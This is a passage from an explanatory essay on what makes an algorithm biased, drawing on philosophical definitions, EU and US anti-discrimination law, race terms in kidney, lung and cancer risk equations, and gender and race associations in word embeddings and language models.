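The first algorithm finds 7 more patients in M and 10 more among the others, so both groups' chances improve, but a gap opens between them. A strong egalitarian would forbid it. A moderate egalitarian could allow it but would want its makers to keep working on the gap, and a prioritarian might also want further improvements for M. Sufficientarians, classical liberals and libertarians may see nothing wrong, since 97 percent is plausibly enough and nobody has used force or deceit. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that if even one of these last three views is reasonable, people shouldn't attribute bias to the algorithm.

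The second algorithm finds 189 patients in total, compared with the graders' 180, but members of M would be better off without it. Sufficientarians and classical liberals can object that the care of M's members has fallen below a decent minimum. A libertarian can object that patients expect at least the standard of care, meaning what a doctor's peers would regard as competent, and that giving them less is a kind of deception. Even a utilitarian can object, because using the graders for M and the algorithm for everyone else would find 190. Using the algorithm on everybody is therefore wrong on every view, and critics may call it biased for that reason.

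Muralidharan and colleagues then add some history to the first version. Members of M are at least 20 percent of people with diabetes but only 7.3 percent of those referred. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, so they can't afford time off for screening, and poorer education has left them less aware of why it matters. Among 1,000 screened patients who need a referral, about 73 belong to M. The graders refer about 66 of them and 834 of the others, while the algorithm refers about 71 and 927. M's share of referrals drops from 7.3 to 7.1 percent even though more of its members are referred. Muralidharan and colleagues say one can reasonably deny that this is wrong, because ending discrimination at work isn't a diagnostic tool's job, and perhaps not a doctor's either.

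The cases draw on a real screening tool from Singapore that was less effective for the Malay minority than for the Chinese majority. In *The permissibility of biased AI in a biased world*, Muyskens et al. (2024), who include Muralidharan and Savulescu, call the tool biased but permissible. They would accept remaining bias if the tool reduces the influence of biases, even when overall inequality grows, or if the benefits are large and shared by every group. The 2025 paper would not call such a tool "biased" in public debate.

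### Does the definition protect the status quo?

Muralidharan and colleagues end with a definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- using it violates distributive justice even by the most permissive of the reasonable standards; and
- nobody can reasonably deny that the violation came about through its users shirking their responsibilities.

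They suggest that the most permissive reasonable standard is libertarian or classical liberal, unless someone shows that those views are unreasonable or that a more permissive view is reasonable.

Muralidharan and colleagues' condition about accuracy causes trouble for their own opening example. If accuracy means calibration, the bank's algorithm is equally accurate for both groups and can't be biased, whatever justice requires. They define accuracy, however, by the distance between prediction and reality. Measured by average squared error, the algorithm is less accurate for the minority (0.145 compared with 0.096), but only because repayment is harder to predict among people with weak records, which is not what the bank's critics object to. Under the same condition, an honestly scored literacy test for voters would not count as biased if it measured reading equally well in every group. Yet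 the paper cites the literacy tests that once kept Black Americans from voting as a wrong that a good definition should capture.

The other conditions do favour existing practice. In the paper's words, "the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories wins out". The bank can keep its policy if even one reasonable view permits it, so its critics must show that every reasonable view forbids it. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) criticises this arrangement, in which preserving the social order is the default and only proposals for radical change require a justification.

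But the definition protects whatever policy is in place, including a redistributive one. Suppose the bank already made 100 extra loans to minority applicants with weak records, and someone called this biased against the majority. An egalitarian could reasonably disagree, so that accusation would fail too.

It also takes its benchmark from current practice. The graders' 90 percent separates the acceptable algorithm from the biased one. If doctors everywhere adopted the first algorithm, 97 percent might become the standard of care for M, and an algorithm that found 95 percent would then fall short.

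Muralidharan and colleagues reply to the charge that libertarians would excuse almost anything. They argue that even libertarians who oppose a law against it would think a lender does wrong when it rejects a Black applicant and accepts a White one with the same risk, and could favour social pressure against it. A company that hires with a test unrelated to the job harms its own shareholders. And because libertarians tend to regard taxes for welfare as wrongful takings, they would object to any inequality in how a state algorithm distributes that money. These replies don't apply to a private bank whose criteria actually predict repayment.

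One could also apply the requirement to the bank, which exercises power over people who need credit. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, uses the same ideal in roughly this way to explain what justification decision-makers owe the people their algorithms affect. If the bank had to find reasons that every reasonable applicant could accept, an egalitarian could object to its policy just as a libertarian can object to the criticism, so neither side would win by default. Finally, reasonable people may reject the requirement itself, and then demanding that campaigners obey it would violate that same requirement.

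### Law in place of moral agreement

A society has to regulate banks even while philosophers disagree about justice. Legislation offers a public standard that people can consult whatever their theory of justice. This is why Lopez, whose typology of bias came up in connection with the Austrian employment algorithm, took the meaning of structural inequality from anti-discrimination law.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most credit scoring. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The Act doesn't define bias, but it requires developers to look for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures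 to detect, prevent and reduce them.

If Article 10 applied to the hospital's model, the clinic's files would fail as unrepresentative and the files with missed diagnoses would fail because of their errors. The complete and correct files would pass both tests, so any objection to them would have to come from the rules on health, fundamental rights and discrimination. The same goes for the bank. EU law prohibits a neutral-looking rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, so a court would mainly have to decide whether the bank could avoid them in a less harmful way.

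A bank can't compare its approvals across ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Amendments to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened the legal basis for using it to counter bias, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. The new *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for such limits and for strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

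US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades the regulation that implements it also recognised disparate impact, which made lenders liable for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended this. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that under the old "effects test", such a policy was open to challenge unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet by less unequal means.

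Under that test, the bank would have had to explain why it approved 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and it could have cited the risk of default. A challenger might then have shown that rent payments predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer members of the minority. If no such alternative existed, the bank would probably have won. Hellman sees such rules as a way to weed out policies that compound injustice without a good enough reason.

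In April 2026, following a presidential directive, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, to concentrate on intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July, but a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

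The bank's legal position now depends on what the loan is for. Disparate impact claims over home loans remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains, but the change matters for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. Some states, such as New Jersey, still recognise disparate impact under their own laws. So the same algorithm, trained on the same accurate data, may be open to federal challenge over mortgages but not over credit cards. NCLC adds that the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups with special social needs. A bank that agreed with Hellman has lost one way of acting on that view.

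If "bias" means "unlawful disparate impact," then some lending algorithms stopped being biased in July, even though neither the applicants nor the algorithms changed that month. That definition is acceptable in a compliance report, but it is hard to take seriously as a test of whether a bank treats people unjustly.

### What the law leaves out

In the invented figures, the bank turns away 900 people with weak records, of whom 630 would have repaid. A third of those 630 belong to the majority. They may be poor because a factory closed or because their parents were poor, and they find it just as hard as the others to show that they are a good risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a name for this problem, "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people who would repay have few ways to prove it, because they share so many features with people who wouldn't.

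Discrimination law offers little to the majority applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against people because their income comes from public assistance, but not because it is low. A luck egalitarian would find this hard to defend, since people don't choose to be born poor any more than they choose their ethnicity. Eidelson could defend part of it by arguing that racial inequality does special damage, though an equally persistent class divide might do some of the same damage.

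Legislators could hardly treat poverty exactly as they treat race, because a lender can ignore an applicant's race entirely but has to consider whether the applicant can afford the repayments. Narrower rules are possible, and Hellman cites laws that prohibit the use of credit scores when poverty is the likely cause of a low score.

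## Race in clinical equations: a correction of bias or an instance of it?

US law forbids lenders to mark an applicant down for being Black, but for decades doctors used equations that adjusted patients' results by race. Laboratories multiplied Black patients' kidney results by a fixed number, and lung clinics compared Black patients' results with a lower normal value. Doctors disagree about whether these race terms correct a bias or are one. The answer depends largely on whether a term stands for a biological difference, the effect of injustice on people's bodies, or an error in what doctors measure or record.

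### One blood test, two kidney results

Doctors express kidney function as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly requires tracking how fast a marker substance leaves the body, so laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and the kidneys remove from the blood. Creatinine is a proxy for kidney function, so a high level suggests weak kidneys, but large muscles can also raise it.

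NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney institute, gives the 2009 equation that was the most common in the United States until laboratories began to drop race. For a man whose creatinine level $C$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre,

$$\text{GFR}=141\left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159\ \text{(if he is Black)}.$$

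For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the creatinine part is 0.194 and the age part is 0.656, so his GFR is $141\times0.194\times0.656\approx17.9$. If he is Black, the last factor raises it to 20.8. US patients can start collecting waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to 20, so a White man with this blood test result qualified and a Black man did not. At that age, a White man reached 20 at a creatinine level of 3.2 and a Black man at 3.6. A man with one Black and one White parent could get either result, depending on the race recorded for him.

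The 2021 equation, which NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* now recommends in its place, leaves out race and slightly changes the other numbers. It gives any 60-year-old man with this blood test result a GFR of 19.2, and all men of that age reach 20 at a creatinine level of 3.4. Black men therefore qualify earlier than before, and other men qualify later.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the equation, compared estimates with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median errors.

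| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Some hospitals had deleted the race coefficient, which made the estimates much too low for Black patients. Refitting the equation spread the error across all patients. Both methods increased the difference in error between Black patients and others from 3.2 to 7.6.

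So the coefficient corrected a real measurement bias, because Black participants in the original studies had more creatinine in their blood at the same measured GFR. It also overcorrected in the newer data, where raising the results by about 10 percent instead of 16 would have brought the median error for Black patients close to zero. Removing race reversed the direction of that error without making it noticeably smaller. An estimate that's too high can delay treatment and a place on the transplant list, while one that's too low can lead to a needless diagnosis or keep a patient from drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Someone who thinks the delays did more harm can prefer the 2021 equation without believing it is more accurate.

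Nobody has fully explained the difference in creatinine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces the coefficient to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, which LaShyra Nolen, a doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), calls a racist assumption. Body measurements explain only part of the difference. Among 1,248 US adults with kidney disease, measured GFR was 12.8 percent higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and creatinine level. Adjusting for body composition and the amount of creatinine in urine reduced the gap only to 8.7 percent.

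Whether the extra creatinine comes from genes, diet or hardship matters less for estimating GFR than one might expect, though, because a direct measurement can show how well the kidneys filter in any of these cases. A better proxy can also make the race term unnecessary. Cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, hardly differs between Black and other patients with the same GFR. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, and that their errors differed less between groups. NIDDK prefers the combination but notes that clinics don't yet measure cystatin C routinely.

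NIDDK also warns that the 2021 creatinine equation seems to understate the true racial disparity in kidney failure and death. If the equation underestimates Black patients' GFR and overestimates other patients', Black patients with an estimate of 45 have healthier kidneys than others with the same estimate. Comparing the two groups at equal estimates then hides some of the extra risk that Black patients face, so an equation without race can conceal a reflected inequality.

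### Giving back waiting time

OPTN, the network that runs the US transplant lists, banned race-inclusive formulas on 27 July 2022 and began correcting past waiting times on 5 January 2023 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The correction meant that Black candidates could receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula.

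By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for additional waiting time, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the median gain was 1.7 years and that the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* cautions that hospitals have applied the policy unevenly and that Black patients still don't get transplants equitably.

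Poor records limited the remedy. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction, but 104 of them lacked the laboratory documents to support one, and only 109 received extra time. Patients who saw a kidney specialist late, perhaps because of poor access to care, are less likely to have the old blood tests needed to prove an earlier claim.

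### What counts as a normal lung?

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a reference value for healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of researchers, published reference equations that also used race. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* cites research in which Black people had 12 to 15 percent lower lung function than White people of the same age, sex and height.

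Suppose the reference value is 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man, and that anything below 80 percent of it counts as impaired. A man who blows out 2.9 litres is at 73 percent if he is White and 85 percent if he is Black. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the newer "race-neutral" equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones. If that average is 3.7 litres, the man is at 78 percent whatever his race, so he now counts as impaired if he is Black. A White man who blows out 3.1 litres goes from 78 to 84 percent and no longer counts as impaired.

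This race term sets the standard for what counts as healthy. It doesn't help to estimate a hidden quantity, as the kidney coefficient does, because the spirometer has already measured the air. The cause of the difference between groups therefore matters. If Black people's lungs are smaller in a harmless way, as short people's are, the race-neutral equation labels some healthy people as ill. If dirty air or childhood poverty stunted their lungs, the race-specific equation treats the damage as normal. The hospital in the invented example could make the same mistake with B if damp housing had weakened most members' lungs and doctors compared them only with one another, since few would then seem ill. The reference values could also be wrong because the "healthy" volunteers included people with undetected disease, which would be an error in the record.

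The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but adds that race is a poor substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures matter too. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) also allow for shared genetic and environmental causes and call for studies in more diverse populations.

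If smaller lungs were harmless in Black patients, those patients should be healthier than White patients who blow out the same amount of air. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality in every racial group, and others in which race-adjusted equations predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. These findings count against the claim that smaller lungs are harmless but do not refute it, because other hardships that shorten Black patients' lives could cancel out any health advantage.

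The American Thoracic Society has recommended the race-neutral equation since April 2023. According to Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group that has since adopted it, Khazanchi and colleagues called in a 2025 article for an end to race-based ratings of work-related lung damage. They also called for a remedy for people whose disability or compensation payments may have been too low.

Dropping race from lung function equations doesn't help every Black patient. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the change raised the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, a pattern in which the lungs hold too little air, by nearly 40 percent. This classification can bring treatment or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from a job. In national projections, the race-neutral equations would raise yearly disability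 payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion and lower those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. Roughly 750,000 Black adults would newly fail the lung standard for firefighters, though many would never apply. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, which may spare some patients complications and deny others a cure.

Both sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well overall. For Black patients, the race-neutral equations detect more real illness but also produce more false positives. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether missed illness or a false positive is worse, and the answer could differ between a disability claim and an operation.

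### When a family history is missing

Doctors ask about relatives with colorectal cancer because a family history of it usually raises a person's own risk. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults, recruited mainly through community health centres in the southern United States. Among Black participants, 5.9 percent reported an affected relative and 7.2 percent said they didn't know, compared with 8.4 and 4.4 percent of White participants. Yet a slightly larger share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5 percent against 1.3). *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covers 522,105 patients, found that the availability and detail of family histories in ordinary medical records also varied with race, ethnicity and language.

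Zink and colleagues built one prediction model without race and one with it. In the first, a known family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. The second allowed this effect to differ by race. The table gives the second model's odds relative to White participants with no known family history, with all other inputs equal.

| Group | No known family history | Known family history |
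|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A blank family history was thus much less reassuring for a Black participant, and the model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 69.1 percent of the sample, and adding race raised their share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. The ranking improved only slightly. If one person will develop the cancer and another won't, the chance that the model gives the first a higher risk rose from 60.6 to 61.3 percent.

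The race term raises the predicted odds for Black participants with no known family history by 38 percent. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several factors, including unequal screening, access to care and environment, so the increase probably mostly reflects inequality. The term also removes nearly all of the effect of family history for Black participants, and they consider unequal underreporting an important reason for this.

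But missing entries alone would hardly weaken a predictor that much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an affected relative, which raises their risk from 2 to 4 percent. If the records omit this history for a random half of them, the 50 with a recorded history still have a risk of 4 percent, and the average risk of the other 950 rises only to 2.1 percent. Other errors probably contribute, such as confusion about which cancer a relative had, or family history may really predict less well in this group. The estimate for Black participants is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a family history doing anything from lowering their odds by a quarter to raising them by a third.

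If the race term makes up for poor records, it corrects a measurement bias in a feature, and leaving it out makes the predictions worse for Black patients. If the term reflects worse access to care, it carries a real inequality into the predictions, but a screening programme then has the same reason to use it as the hospital has to test B first. A biological cause would also support earlier screening. The cause still affects how long to keep the term, because a correction for poor records introduces error once doctors record family histories equally well for all patients.

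### Does a race term need a cause?

Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones made an influential case against race terms in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They wrote that many race-adjusted algorithms may direct more attention or resources to White patients than to minorities, and they wanted doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies each correction. The economist Charles Manski quotes and answers them in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021), a defence of race terms. Other critics of race terms argue that race is a social category and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about how a body works. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* records a further concern, that using race terms means judging individuals by their group's average.

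Manski replies that a prediction needs only a statistical association. Doctors ask about breast cancer among a woman's relatives without knowing how much of the link comes from genes and how much from shared surroundings. A social category can carry medical information too, as membership of B does. And using any risk factor means judging people by an average, so critics have to explain why age is acceptable and race isn't.

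The central argument is mathematical. Let $P_x$ be the risk of disease among patients with features $x$, and $P_{xz}$ the risk among those who also share a race $z$. Doctors who know $P_{xz}$ can still give everyone the treatment they would choose from $P_x$ alone, so knowing race can't make the best available decision worse, and it improves that decision whenever the best treatment differs by race. For example, with the earlier cut-off of one in six, the hospital tests all of B if it knows each group's risk, but if it assigns everyone a risk of 15 percent, it tests nobody and misses B's 200 ill members. Manski concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races.

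The proof assumes that the risks are accurate, that doctors use them for the patient's benefit, and that treating one patient doesn't affect another. The last assumption fails for transplants, because a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. Manski also accepts that an equation that predicts the wrong thing is biased whatever its inputs, as when hospital software predicted cost instead of need. The proof doesn't apply to the lung equations, because they define a normal result rather than predict an illness.

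Vyas and colleagues' question about causes is also useful in a way that Manski overlooks. A statistical association is enough to predict risk today, but knowing its cause helps doctors judge when it will change. If the town dried out B's houses, a hospital that had never asked why B was at greater risk might go on adding 10 points.

### How much does leaving out race cost patients?

Manski challenges critics to show that removing race does enough good to outweigh the harm. The answer depends partly on the size of the harm, which *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimates from a US survey of about 18,000 people. A model that used only age and body mass index was badly calibrated. Among Asian Americans with a predicted diabetes risk of 1 percent, about 2 percent had the disease. Adding race largely fixed this, but when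 screening was recommended above a predicted risk of 1.5 percent, 84 percent of Asian people and at least 93 percent of each other group got the same recommendation with or without race in the model.

The recommendations that did change mattered little, because they were for people close to the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening nearly balance. If a screening costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race is worth about $1.50 per person on average, and nearly $8 per Asian person. Coots and colleagues conclude that these gains may not justify using race if, for example, it damages patients' trust in doctors. But $8 is an average over all Asian people in the sample, and a person whose diabetes goes undetected loses much more.

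The same team found a similar pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, by Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, reports that at least 95 percent of people got the same decision whether or not the model used race. This comparison assumed the existing race-aware models were accurate and made race-free versions by averaging over race. A race-free model built from scratch with other useful inputs might do better.

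US heart guidelines now recommend such a model, PREVENT, which doesn't use race. In March 2026 it replaced a calculator that did. Nolen writes in Undark that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed. However, PREVENT also uses data from 6 million patients, while the old calculator relied on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. PREVENT adds kidney health and postcode too, so its accuracy doesn't show that dropping race helped. Postcodes can also carry some of the information that race did.

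Leaving out race does more harm when treatment is scarce. Normally doctors might offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to anyone with a heart disease risk above 7.5 percent, the point where benefits and harms balance. If there were only enough for people above 12 percent, patients just below the new cut-off would lose a treatment that would clearly help them, so underestimating their risk would do more harm. Coots and colleagues measure net benefit on a scale where appropriate treatment of one person with the disease counts as 1. For Black patients, using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 people to the 533 that the race-free model achieves. Without the shortage, the gain was at most 17 for any group and disease they studied.

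## Language models: text that records stereotypes and facts together

A laboratory could remove race from the kidney equation by deleting one factor and refitting the rest, but a language model has no such factor, because what it learns about groups of people is spread across its weights. It learns which words tend to occur together from billions of words of text. What it learns about groups includes both facts and prejudices, and the text has no labels to distinguish them.

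### How words pick up associations

Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and in 900 of them the pronoun is "she". A model trained on these texts to predict the next word will give "she" a probability of about 90 percent in such sentences. The training is the same whether a writer knew that the nurse was a woman or only assumed it.

Word embeddings, an older technique, make these associations easy to measure. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Researchers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gender association of a word $w$ is then

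$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{f\in F}\cos(w,f)-\text{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(w,m),$$

where $F$ contains words such as "she" and "woman" and $M$ words such as "he" and "man". If "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.4 with the female words and 0.3 with the male ones, its score is 0.1.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used such scores to look for associations that psychologists had already found in people by measuring how quickly they pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words. An earlier version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), describes the experiments in detail. The team took vectors trained on about 840 billion words of web text and measured each difference in standard deviations, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Flowers were closer than insects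 to pleasant words, by 1.50. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, by 1.41. Male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family, by 1.81.

The same vectors contained facts. Across 50 occupations, the gender score correlated at 0.90 with women's share of US workers in each occupation in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, it correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name who are women. Caliskan and colleagues call associations of this kind "simply veridical".

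The same calculation on the same text links "nurse" with "she" and African American names with unpleasant words. The first link reflects the fact that most nurses are women. The second is accurate only as a record of how other people write, and reflects nothing about the people who have those names.

### From the world to the text to the model

A correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the proportions are right, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose women hold 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the jobs in five occupations, and a model makes the worker a woman in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its stories about them. The correlation is 1, but the stories show no women working in the first occupation and no men in the last.

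The match also depends on the texts and the occupations. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, applied Caliskan's method to 104 professions with a different set of vectors and found a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the 2010 census. They also found that librarians in English Wikipedia lean male, although the profession in the United States is strongly associated with women. They attribute this to Wikipedia mostly discussing librarians in high posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, which men have usually held. Even if every article were correct, the text would be a biased sample for learning about librarians in general.

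A model can exaggerate patterns in its training text. If it gives "she" a probability of 80 percent and always writes the most likely word, it will write "she" every time. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "she" 80 percent of the time. The same learned probabilities can therefore reproduce a rate or exaggerate it, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the training data.

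Bommasani and Liang tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, exaggerates the gender bias in its training text. They compared that text with the model's internal representations of words and 250,000 samples of its writing. The internal representations had stronger gender associations than the training text, but the writing had slightly weaker ones. The writing result is a counterexample to the common belief that models always amplify the bias in their data, though one small model from 2019 is weak evidence about current ones. The stronger internal associations could also affect the model's output if a developer trained it further for another task.

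### Keep the associations or remove them?

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, distinguish descriptive accuracy, which for a language model means matching how people use words, from normative correctness, which means matching how they ought to. Their standard example is a set of word vectors that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". (The example is less damning than it looks. As they mention in a note, programs that solve such analogies often can't return a word from the question, which would rule out "computer programmer".) They argue that developers face a dilemma:

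- If they keep the associations, the model may perpetuate or amplify prejudice.
- If they remove them, the model becomes less accurate and may withhold information that would help people recognise and fight injustice.

The dilemma arises only when a model's output is objectionable because it is accurate. It did not arise when Google Translate turned a Turkish passage about John's brother, a nurse, into "Did you meet John's brother? She is a nurse." The passage says that the nurse is a man, so correcting the translation does not reduce its accuracy.

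The first horn of the dilemma holds even if a model doesn't exaggerate the bias in its training text. Deery and Bailey point out that a model's output may reach many more people than the original texts did, and that what those people write may train later models. But the danger depends on how the model is used. If a politician makes a sexist remark, speech-recognition software has to transcribe it accurately, and cleaning it up would protect him from criticism. A chatbot that gave the same remark as its own answer to a question about marriage would be spreading it.

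The second horn of the dilemma is weaker. Deery and Bailey discuss a Google image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Users might then fail to notice how few women reach the top. Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were accurate to begin with. Even if they had been, Google could have shown a variety of people and stated the 5 percent figure beside the images. Researchers who study prejudice can likewise keep an unaltered model for their own use. Losing the information is unavoidable only when a single output has to both show a variety of people and convey the real proportion, as when a teacher asks for one picture of a typical boardroom in 2018.

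Critics of large language models also deny that the models are accurate. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that web text underrepresents marginalised people, so a developer can't defend a model's prejudices as a faithful record of how people speak. Deery and Bailey answer that a model trained on everything anyone has ever written would still link "nurse" with "she". That is probably right, but nobody has such a model. A developer who wants to keep an association because it is accurate should first have to show that it is. Even a model that accurately records how people speak can be wrong about the people themselves, so employment statistics are a better source for how many nurses are women.

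Associations are also harder to remove than the dilemma implies. Bommasani and Liang examined eight cases in which researchers had "debiased" word vectors. Every method improved the score it was designed to improve, but by Bommasani and Liang's measure, seven of the eight left the bias unchanged or made it worse. A developer can therefore lose accuracy without getting rid of the prejudice. This supports Deery and Bailey's advice to leave the underlying model alone and control its outputs for each application. Google Translate does this when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender.

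### Biased compared with what?

Bommasani and Liang could reach a different verdict on debiasing because a bias score depends on how one defines it. They define social bias as the distance between the associations one observes and a reference that the user has to state. If $p_g$ is the observed share for group $g$ and $r_g$ the reference share, their default measure is

$$\text{bias}=\sum_g\left|p_g-r_g\right|.$$

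Suppose women are 80 percent of a country's nurses, but 90 percent of the nurses in a model's training text. The table scores three invented models by the share of their stories in which the nurse is a woman.

| Female nurses in the stories | Compared with equal shares | Compared with the workforce | Compared with the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
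| 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A different model comes out least biased under each reference. The score also doesn't show the direction of the gap. A model that made 65 percent of its nurses women would score 0.30 against the workforce, the same as the model with 95 percent, although the first understates the real difference and the second exaggerates it. To tell them apart, a tester has to report the sign of the gap as well as its size.

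In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) reduce the choice of reference to two definitions of bias: the gap between a model's picture of the world and the real world, or the gap between that picture and an ideal world. They observe that machine learning research generally uses the second definition, with equality between groups as the ideal.

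The definitions differ widely in the hospital example. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how common the disease is in group B, where the true rate is 20 percent but would be 10 percent in an ideal town without the damp housing.

| The chatbot's answer | Gap from the real world | Gap from the ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| "20 percent" | 0 | 10 points |
| "10 percent" | 10 points | 0 |

The second definition rewards a false answer. A person can want both groups to be equally healthy and still want the truth about how healthy they are now, so the first definition is better for questions of fact. It doesn't work for advice, because real hospitals may give bad advice. For advice, the reference has to be an ideal of how to act in the actual town, where the hospital should test B first.

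Choi and colleagues choose the real-world definition because they study how models describe countries, and they think the duty of equal treatment applies less to countries than to people. In one test, a model votes on a draft resolution as a member of the UN Security Council, and they compare its vote with the country's real one, which is a clear reference. In another, they tell the model that one of the five permanent members vetoed a resolution that actually passed, and ask which member probably did it. They count the model as biased if its answers concentrate on one country. But a model that named the country that uses its veto most often would be relying on a real difference, so here they seem to use equality as the reference instead.

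### Recognising when a difference matters

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. More than half of the benchmarks also don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. For example, they compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" without defining the correct completions.

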